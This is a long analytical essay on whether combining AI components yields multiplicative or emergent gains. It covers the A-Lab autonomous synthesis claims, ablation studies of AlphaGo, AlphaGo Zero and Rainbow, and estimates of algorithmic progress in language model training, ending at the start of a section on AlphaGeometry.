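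In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, the chemists Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 materials that the Berkeley team had claimed, including two that needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. The calculations had predicted ordered versions, in which each element has its own position. An ordered version would often count as a new material, but X-rays may not show whether a sample is ordered if its elements scatter X-rays similarly.

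Two components had therefore failed in ways that made each other's errors harder to notice. The prediction software did not account for disorder and proposed ordered crystals as new targets. The identification software then matched those targets to the X-ray data without adequately testing whether a known material would fit equally well. Leeman and colleagues identified automated analysis of diffraction patterns as a bottleneck. Faster robots don't remove this bottleneck, because they produce more patterns for the same unreliable software to analyze.

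Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied in December 2023 with more data supporting the results. According to Chemistry World, Ceder had "no doubt" that a human could analyze the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. That is a fair defense of the experiment, but it doesn't justify the word "novel" in the paper's title.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) dropped that word in their formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that they had meant materials new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalyzed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. Without the removed compound, the count is 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. Independent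 reviewers checked the new analysis, so there is good evidence that the A-Lab made most of its targets, but the claim that it discovered dozens of materials no longer holds.

### Separating the robots from the AI

The other argument for such laboratories is speed. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) said the A-Lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a human. During the 17-day run it tested 355 recipes, or about 21 a day. At that pace, the claim holds only if a human needs between two and five days per sample. The comparison also measures more than the effect of automation. As Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* points out, the A-Lab's speed depends on the national laboratory's data systems and supercomputers, which would help a human chemist too.

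A better test keeps the robots and changes only how the next experiment is chosen. Gongora and colleagues ran such a test in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (2020). They used 3D printers and a robot arm to make small plastic structures and crush them to measure their toughness. One search ran 1,800 tests on a fixed grid of designs. In the other, a statistical program chose each design based on the earlier results, and it needed almost 60 times fewer tests to find high-performing structures. However, a grid is a weak baseline, because a human engineer would also have stopped testing designs that kept failing.

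Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected many such comparisons in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*. In the median case, the AI-guided search reached its goal with about a sixth as many experiments as a reference strategy such as random sampling. The reduction tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust, which is where a blind search wastes the most experiments. These comparisons isolate the AI's contribution much better than the A-Lab's success rate does.

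They don't show an emergent gain from joining AI to robots, because they lack the other half of the factorial test, in which people carry out the experiments by hand. If robots run 20 times as many experiments a day and AI cuts the number needed to a sixth, multiplying the gains predicts that the laboratory will reach its goal 120 times as fast. One reason to expect a smaller gain is that a robot that heats 20 samples together is most efficient when it has all 20 recipes at the start, but the AI chooses best when it has each result before selecting the next experiment.

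Adesiji and colleagues found another sign that the two gains may overlap. The AI's advantage in the quality of the best result was greatest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 50 to 100 experiments for five variables. The advantage then shrinks, because even random sampling finds good materials if it tests enough of them. A human who can run only 60 experiments may therefore gain more from the AI's advice than a robot that can run thousands.

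Automated laboratories could still greatly speed up materials research, because testing is so far behind prediction. Leeman and colleagues cite up to 2.2 million crystals that Google DeepMind's software had predicted to be stable, compared with about 200,000 entries in the main database of known inorganic structures. At 58 targets every 17 days, one A-Lab would need almost 1,800 years to try all the predicted crystals. A hundred would need 18 years, but that gain would come from building more laboratories, and the rate of testing would stop rising once they were all running.

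## Game-playing programs tested with parts removed

A laboratory has to repeat its experiments to find out what its robots achieve without AI. Testing a game-playing program is much easier, because the developers can switch off one component and let the program play a few hundred more games. Google DeepMind published unusually full tests of this kind for two systems, AlphaGo in 2016 and Rainbow in 2017. Newer programs outperform both, but the tests still show how components behave alone and together.

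### How AlphaGo worked

In the board game Go, a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can examine every line of play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three components that reduce the work:

- The policy network suggests moves. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time.
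- The value network looks at a position and estimates who will win.
- Playouts finish the game at high speed. A crude model picks plausible moves at random for both sides until someone wins. It predicts human moves only 24% of the time, but it needs 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

AlphaGo uses a tree search to combine its policy network, value network and playouts. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of possible moves. At each step, it chooses the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the probability that the policy network gives the move, and it shrinks each time the search tries that move. The search therefore starts by favoring moves the policy network rates as likely and gradually shifts to those with the best average results. When it reaches a new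 position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one playout and uses that number to update the average result of every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

### Seven of eight combinations

Silver and colleagues rated seven versions of AlphaGo on the Elo scale, which derives ratings from who beats whom. All ran on one machine with five seconds per move. For comparison, Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the tournament, had a rating of 1929, and the European champion Fan Hui had a rating of 2908.

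| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | off | 1517 |
| off | on | off | 1655 |
| off | off | on | 1457 |
| on | on | off | 2177 |
| on | off | on | 2416 |
| off | on | on | 2077 |
| on | on | on | 2890 |

No component alone matched Crazy Stone, but every pair beat it. The version with all three switched off is missing, so the table can't show what a component adds to nothing. It does show what each adds to the others:

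| Component | Added to one other | Added to both others |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 522 (value network), 959 (playouts) | 813 |
| Value network | 660 (policy network), 620 (playouts) | 474 |
| Playouts | 899 (policy network), 422 (value network) | 713 |

Leaving one of the three components on makes it possible to calculate the interaction between the other two. With the value network on, the policy network adds 522 points and playouts add 422, but together they add 1,235, which is 291 more than the sum of their separate gains. This makes sense because playouts are more useful when the policy network directs them to promising moves.

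The other two interactions are negative. With playouts on, the two networks together add 146 points less than the sum of their separate gains. One reason may be that they shared the machine's eight graphics processors (GPUs), while a network used without the other had all eight. But the full program was only 40 points weaker with four GPUs than with eight, so sharing probably explains only part of the shortfall.

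With the policy network on, adding both the value network and playouts gains 186 points less than the sum of their separate gains. Both evaluate positions, so their functions partly overlap. The baseline also exaggerates the shortfall. The version with only the policy network doesn't search, so adding either of the other components also adds search, and the sum counts the benefit of search twice.

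Switching off a component during play also doesn't remove its effect on training. The value network learned to predict winners by training on games that a version of the policy network had played against itself, so much of the "value network only" program's skill still came from a policy network.

### How the scale changes the verdict

The Elo scale is logarithmic, so adding points multiplies the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. With the positive interaction of 291 points, the odds were about five times as high as multiplying the separate gains would give. With the interactions of −146 and −186, they were less than half and about a third as high, respectively.

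When measured by plain win rates, the result depends on the opponent. Silver and colleagues also published each version's results against Crazy Stone, in even games and in games where Crazy Stone started with four extra stones. The last two columns below show the additive rule applied to those win rates, in percentage points.

| Pair (third component on) | Elo | Even games | Crazy Stone has four extra stones |
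|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network and playouts | +291 | −18 | +50 |
| Policy network and value network | −146 | −73 | +9 |
| Value network and playouts | −186 | −64 | +12 |

In even games all three interactions are negative because the policy network and playouts already won 98% of games, which left the value network almost nothing to add. With four extra stones, Crazy Stone won every recorded game against the versions with only one component, but the full program won 77% of its games, so the same components appear to strengthen one another. Three of the six figures (−18, +9 and +12) are within the margin of error, but the shift between the two columns is larger than that margin. AlphaGo can therefore be presented as a case of either synergy or diminishing returns, depending on the choice of opponent.

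Elo avoids the ceiling, but it assumes that one number can describe a program's strength against every opponent. That assumption fails for the version with only the policy network. It is rated 560 points below the version with the value network and playouts, so it should have won 4% of their games, but it won 48%. If its rating were calculated from those games alone, it would be about 550 points higher, and the interaction would change from −186 to about +360.

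Some interactions between AlphaGo's parts don't depend on the scale used to measure performance, because the same change helps in one setting and harms in another. Silver and colleagues tested a larger policy network that averaged its outputs over eight rotated and mirrored copies of the board. It won 69% of games against the standard network without search, but 5% within AlphaGo's search, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5 and the search could examine far fewer positions.

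AlphaGo's policy network was first trained on human games, then trained further by playing against itself. The new version beat the old one in more than 80% of games without search but worked less well inside AlphaGo, so choosing the best version of each component separately would have produced a weaker program. Silver and colleagues suspect that the network trained only on human games produces a wider variety of good moves for the search to explore.

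### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In the 2016 program, removing the playouts lowered its rating by 713 points, about as much as taking away seven of its eight GPUs. DeepMind removed them for good in AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero also did without human games and handcrafted descriptions of the board, and it merged the policy and value networks into one. It started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. For every position, the search found better moves than the network had suggested. The network then learned to imitate the search, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

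| Version | Date | Elo rating | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5185 | 4 TPUs |

(AlphaGo Fan is the 2016 program spread over many machines. TPUs are Google's own AI chips. The first three dates are those of the programs' matches against professionals, and the last is that of publication.)

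The most informative comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design, training method and search as AlphaGo Zero but kept the playouts and handcrafted features and began its training with human games. Zero was rated 327 points higher and won their match by 89 games to 11. Because Zero was built without all three, the match can't show whether each removal helped or whether one helped enough to outweigh any harm from the others.

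In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues tested the effect of learning from human games by training a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

Playouts probably became unnecessary because the network's evaluations improved. If the network and the playouts make independent errors, an equal average of the two is more accurate than the network alone only when the playouts' mean squared error is less than three times the network's. Above that ratio, equal averaging makes the estimate worse, and the playouts also take up computing time. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) similarly say that the program relies on its high-quality networks instead of playouts. They think all the design changes helped,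 but credit most of the gain to the new training method.

The tree search remained essential. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3055, which was 2,130 points lower than the full program's. In the 2016 version, the policy network alone was rated 1,373 points lower than the full program.

Silver and colleagues also tested two changes to the network in all four combinations. One was a newer "residual" design, in which information can skip layers, and the other was the merger of the policy and value networks. They report a gain of over 600 Elo points from the first and about another 600 from the second, which suggests that the Elo gains roughly add. Each change would multiply the odds of winning by about 30, and both together by about 1,000.

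None of this made progress accelerate. Between the dates in the table, the ratings rose by about 119 points a month, then 112, then 36. Because Elo is logarithmic, this is a slowdown by the stricter standard for acceleration. However, the later versions used far fewer processors, so the ratings understate how much the methods improved. Gains during training also slowed, despite the feedback between network and search. The first version of Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, while the final version, which had a larger network, trained for 40 days to finish about 1,400 points above AlphaGo Lee.

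In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) simplified the design again so that it could also learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program AlphaZero no longer used the Go board's symmetry, and it no longer tested each new network against the best previous one before using it to generate games. After training separately for each game, it lost none of 100 games to the chess program Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a program could be both general and strong.

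AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This is weak evidence that the simplifications helped, because the margin of error for 100 games is about ten percentage points and AlphaZero had trained on twice as many positions. The result does show that the features AlphaZero dropped were not needed for play at that level.

### Rainbow's six additions

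Rainbow combines improvements to DQN (deep Q-network), a learning algorithm that DeepMind introduced in 2013. DQN learns to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Its network estimates how many points will follow each possible action. DQN stores its last million experiences and trains on random samples of them.

By 2017 researchers had published many improvements to DQN, most of them tested separately. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of them and then removed them one at a time. The full combination had a median score of 223% over 57 games, compared with 79% for DQN, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the level of a human expert.

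| Addition | What it does | Score when added to DQN | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Corrects a tendency to overrate actions | 117% | Little change |
| Prioritized replay | Trains more often on surprising experiences | 140%* | Large drop |
| Dueling networks | Rates the situation and the actions separately | 151%* | No significant change |
| Multi-step learning | Counts the next three rewards before relying on an estimate | not tested | Large drop |
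| Distributional learning | Predicts the range of possible scores, not just the average | 164% | Drop, but only later in training |
| Noisy networks | Add adjustable noise so that the program explores | 118% | Smaller drop |

(* Together with double Q-learning.)

Rainbow beat the best single addition by 59 points. Double Q-learning, distributional learning and noisy networks added 38, 85 and 39 points to DQN, while prioritized replay and dueling networks added 23 and 34 points to double Q-learning. Adding these five gains to DQN's score gives 298%, and multiplying them gives about 560%, even without counting multi-step learning. Rainbow scored well below both. The comparison is rough, because medians don't add up exactly and some of the scores come from other papers. But Rainbow also fell short in a second set of tests, in which games began from positions that human players had reached. It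 scored 153%, compared with the 226% predicted by addition.

Double Q-learning raised DQN's score by nearly half when added on its own, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Hessel and colleagues suggest that distributional learning had already dealt with the problem double Q-learning corrects, which is overrating actions. Their version of distributional learning could not predict a total reward above 10, while actual totals were often higher, so Rainbow tended to underrate actions instead. Prioritized replay had the smallest gain of the five when added on its own, yet it was one of the two most important parts of Rainbow, which did better with it than without it in 53 of the 57 games.

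The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the additions are often complementary because each repairs a different fault. Hessel and colleagues found that removing either dueling networks or double Q-learning from Rainbow changed little, so this explanation fits those two less well than it fits prioritized replay and multi-step learning. The finding is also hard to reconcile with their statement that all but one of the components brought clear benefits.

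Testing every combination of parts would have required 64 versions of the program. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimate that properly testing one version takes 34,200 GPU hours, with five runs of five days for each of the 57 games. At that rate, testing all 64 would have taken one GPU about 250 years.

### Later tests of Rainbow's parts

Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the experiment on nine much simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, which let them run each version 10 or 100 times. They added each component to DQN and also removed each one from Rainbow. The full combination was still the best overall choice. But distributional learning, the best single addition on Atari, made DQN worse on some tasks, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved the results.

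They also found an interaction outside the six changes that Rainbow's makers had counted. DQN's designers adjusted the network with a method called RMSProp and measured its errors with a formula called the Huber loss. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tends to work better than the ordinary squared error. With Adam, a newer method, the squared error works better, and on some tasks this combination lets plain DQN beat the full Rainbow program. Rainbow uses Adam and the original DQN did not, so some of Rainbow's lead may come from this seventh change.

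The clearest positive interaction is between memory size and multi-step learning. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) increased the memory from one million experiences to ten million. This improved DQN's performance by 0.1% and a simplified Rainbow's by 28.7%. By adding and removing components, the researchers traced the larger gain to multi-step learning, which the simplified Rainbow used and DQN did not.

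Other researchers changed Rainbow's design. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports a median score close to the original's with one twentieth of the data, using a version without distributional learning. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) added six more improvements. They also dropped double Q-learning, which one of the new components had made obsolete, and replaced the original form of distributional learning with a newer one. Their program scored 7.4 times the human level on 60 Atari games, compared with 1.9 times for Rainbow. Both figures are averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of the results.

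Most of that gain came from one component, a larger network design called Impala. On a subset of five games, Rainbow with Impala alone scored 6.3, and the full combination scored 7.7. Two of the other additions lowered the score, but Clark and colleagues kept them because they save computation. One cuts the number of parameters by 77%. The other plays many copies of a game at once, and training would take more than four times as long without it.

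## Improvements to language model training, 2012 to 2023

Developers can test a language model in the same way as a game-playing program, by putting an old part back and measuring the effect, usually as the extra computation needed to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better training methods halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the total gain in efficiency at 22,000-fold and tried to trace it to particular inventions.

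### Computation saved as a measure of progress

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If a new method needs 10 units of computation to match the old one's performance with 30, the gain is threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that an improvement shifts the curve to the left on a graph of capability against computation. Effective compute is the actual computation multiplied by this gain, which equals the computation the old method would have needed for the same performance.

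Ho and colleagues did not train models with and without each invention. They analyzed 231 published models, using a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters in a model, and D is the amount of text used to train it. Constant annual percentage growth in the effective values of N and D represents improvements in methods. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates combine into a single rate for effective computation.

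The formula assumes that a year of progress saves the same share of computation for small models as for large ones. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β differed or changed over time. These fitted almost as well, so the published record could not rule out that some inventions help large models more than small ones.

The total is also very uncertain. At one doubling every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain takes 9.6 years. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Over the same 9.6 years, the gain would be about 9-million-fold with a 5-month doubling time and about 300-fold with a 14-month one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that the true figure may be about ten times lower, because the newer models in such data also tend to be larger.

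### Small changes that did not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues started with the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. Its attention heads can use information from any earlier token directly, whereas the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes one token at a time and carries a running summary forward.

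Researchers trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block of the network, not after | 1.87 |
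| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the size of learning steps | under 1.05 |

Next, they built a "Retro" transformer that reversed changes to normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. It should also have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9.

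The last two columns below put the gains on a logarithmic scale by counting them in doublings.

| Comparison | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Predicted doublings | Measured doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 1.83 | 0.41 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 4.44 | 2.98 |

Both combinations delivered just over a third of the predicted factor. Measured in doublings, the first delivered 22% of the prediction and the second 67%, but both fell short by nearly the same amount, 1.4 to 1.5 doublings. The second combination therefore contains almost no interaction beyond that in the first. It adds the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, which is worth a factor of about six in both the prediction and the measurement. Successive steps always multiply in this way. If an LSTM needs six times as much computation as the Retro transformer, which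 needs 1.33 times as much as the modern transformer, the LSTM needs about eight times as much as the modern transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues call the gains sub-multiplicative, which is correct for gains measured by removal. Ablations count a positive interaction more than once, as in the first example with components A and B. A combined gain smaller than the product of the individual gains is therefore a sign that modern components depend on one another, not that they interfere with one another. Gundlach and colleagues offer a similar explanation, comparing the ablations to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

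Taken at face value, the figures imply that some changes helped in one setting and harmed in another. Moving normalization back to its old position multiplied the computation needed by 1.87, but reversing all four changes multiplied it by only 1.33. The model with the old placement and otherwise modern parts therefore needed 1.4 times as much computation as the one with old parts throughout.

This inference is fragile because the comparison mixes two methods. The ablation figures come from individual training runs, while 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that individual runs gave 2.7 for the four changes together and 5.9 for the comparison with the LSTM. On that basis, the four changes fell only 24% short of the predicted 3.55, and the apparent reversal disappears. The matching prediction for the LSTM comparison is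 about 7.8 instead of 21.7. The components probably interact, but most of the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 may come from the change of method.

### Transformers and LSTMs at different scales

The ablations left most of the historical gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the 7.9-fold gain by estimates from other research of the gains from better training data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The product was about 76, so a factor of 290 remained unexplained.

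They therefore trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. For each, they subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. The rest fell as a power of the computation C:

- transformer: remaining loss proportional to C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: remaining loss proportional to C^(−0.067)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, which corresponds to the total loss of 5.3 used in the ablations. It needed 29 times as much to reach a remaining loss of 2.5.

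The change comes from the difference in exponents. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much computation, with a transformer and (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much, with an LSTM. The gap between them therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6. In general, each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation widens the gap by a factor of about 2.4.

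This makes the transformer a scale-dependent improvement, one whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of computation used. On the logarithmic scale, this is also a positive interaction between a design and the size of the budget, rather than between two inventions. The transformer's lead grew with spending on computers, so it also made extra spending more worthwhile. AdamW and the four later changes showed almost no such effect.

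### Rebalancing data and model size

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers divided computation between model size and training text. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied how loss falls with scale and recommended putting most additional computation into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should instead grow in roughly equal proportion.

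Gundlach and colleagues used a loss formula from the Chinchilla study to calculate how much extra computation the older Kaplan rule requires. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A model sized by the Chinchilla formula can match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less computation.

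The same formula gives a gain of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations and about 7 at 10²³. The gain grows because the balance prescribed by the Kaplan rule gets further from the best one as budgets increase. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* therefore treats the change as correcting a single mistake in choosing settings that developers otherwise kept close to their best values. Nobody knows how many developers followed the Kaplan rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

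### Two changes and 88% of the gain

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 budgets. They got a total gain of 3,360.

| Change | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the four small changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
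| Together | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two changes account for most of the progress only when shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. The first two factors multiply to about 1,300, and their logarithms add up to 88% of the logarithm of the total, 3,360. Logarithms are the natural way to divide up a product because the shares then add to 100%, which they don't on an ordinary scale. The factor in the third row has a share of only 12%, but without it the total would fall by 61%, to about 1,300.

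That still leaves a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, other inventions or errors in their exponents could explain it. The two figures also cover slightly different periods. Gundlach and colleagues spread their total of 3,360 over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year, while a doubling every eight months produces 22,000 in 9.6 years. Over eleven years it would produce about 93,000, and the unexplained gap would be 28-fold.

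The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument because the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and the 2023 compute budget is about 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. If the curves could also shift at that point, it would range from 17 to 2.16 million. In each case, most of the gain would still come from the two scale-dependent changes.

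Better settings for LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since engineers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and few tried with LSTMs. Later research traced the Kaplan rule's error partly to its reliance on small models, and this extrapolation may be wrong for the same reason. The exponents of the modern and Retro transformers also differ slightly, at 0.093 and 0.089. If that difference is real, it would roughly double the gain from the four "scale-invariant" changes at 2023 budgets.

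Some outside estimates support a large role for the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 77-fold gain over LSTMs at 2017 budgets. Ho and colleagues (2024) put the gain at 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20- to 50-fold at about 10¹⁹ operations.

### Progress relative to what

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last but with no new methods. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because of the added computation alone, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

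Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much computation an LSTM would need today, and the second measures how much developers have recently learned. A forecaster who wants to know whether invention is speeding up needs the second. Even the first shows no acceleration on a logarithmic scale, because the computation used to train notable models has grown exponentially, by about 4.1-fold a year, and a gain that scales as a power of that computation also grows exponentially.

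Small developers saw much less of this progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over the decade for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies for ten years.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

Genewein and colleagues instead attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many incremental changes that "stack up", not to a small number of breakthroughs like the transformer. The small experiments don't support this for the changes tested, since four of them together improved efficiency by a factor of between 1.33 and 2.7. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, so they could have missed many small improvements there. They cite one dataset whose makers reported a tenfold gain in efficiency, although most historical web datasets in that comparison were within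 a factor of three of one another.

The two accounts also differ partly in what counts as one step. The transformer combined attention, shortcut connections between layers and normalization, all of which researchers had used in earlier networks. Gundlach and colleagues tested it as a single block, so their 352-fold factor may contain the largest emergent gain in the record, or may come mostly from one ingredient. Finding out would require a factorial test of the transformer's original parts at several scales.

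### Whether the yearly factors can be multiplied

The disagreement affects forecasts of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues, for example, multiply yearly gains from hardware, spending and algorithms (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25). The product is correct for years in which all three grew at those rates. It is misleading when a forecaster changes one factor and holds the others fixed, because part of the algorithmic gain may depend on the growth of computation.

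Hardware and spending together raise computation 3.75-fold a year. If the advantage of new methods grows as computation to the power 0.39, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, this growth in computation would account for a factor of roughly 1.7 in the threefold annual algorithmic gain, leaving a factor of roughly 1.8 for the new methods themselves.

| What keeps growing | Simple product | Allowing for scale |
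|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 | 3.15 |
| Algorithms only | 3 | 1.8 |

The correction is probably too large for current models, because it uses the LSTM as its reference. With a recent transformer as the reference, the exponent may be close to zero, and the simple product would then be about right.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a way to measure how much growing computation budgets inflate estimates of progress in training methods. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. The company should also run the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods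 could match that smaller model with 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain at constant computation is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods only a few months apart, so growing budgets inflate their estimates only slightly. Companies have the data to check this, and Davidson urges them to publish it.

### Estimates since 2023

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. Each score depends on the difference between a model's capability and a test's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they have no tests in common. According to Genewein and colleagues, this method shows algorithmic efficiency growing about sixfold a year, which halves the computation required every 4.6 months. Replacing the threefold yearly efficiency gain in their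 calculation with sixfold would double the yearly growth of effective compute to 22.5-fold.

The sixfold figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress accelerated after 2023. The 2024 estimate covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Test scores also reflect everything developers do afterwards, including reinforcement learning. The single scale can show that a newer model needed less computation, but not whether its methods would have helped a small model, so the question of scale dependence remains open.

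In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this count includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that total training computation is now a poor guide to what a model can do.

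According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the best released model, and 0.225 for an internal one. Anthropic measures loss on its own data, so these numbers are not comparable with the 5.3 above. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

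This is consistent with the finding that the largest gains depend on scale, because 10²⁶ operations is more than 7,000 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used. A model can stay below that limit and still benefit fully from methods that only work at large scale. Kaplan's figures don't separate the effect of better methods from that of better data or larger budgets, because nobody outside the company can see what the old methods would have achieved with the same computation.

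Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues add that a scale-dependent improvement may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so researchers may need a great deal of computation to discover that it works.

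## Language models joined to search, tools and proof checkers

Developers can extend what a language model does without changing it by connecting it to a program that does something the model does badly, such as applying logical rules without mistakes or measuring how fast code runs. Some of the clearest emergent gains in AI come from such pairs, because one of the two often scores zero on its own. But general language models can now do alone some of the work that required a pair in 2024, so an emergent gain measured with one model may disappear with the next.

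### A language model and a geometry engine

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems about points, lines and circles. It joins a language model to a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from known ones by fixed rules.

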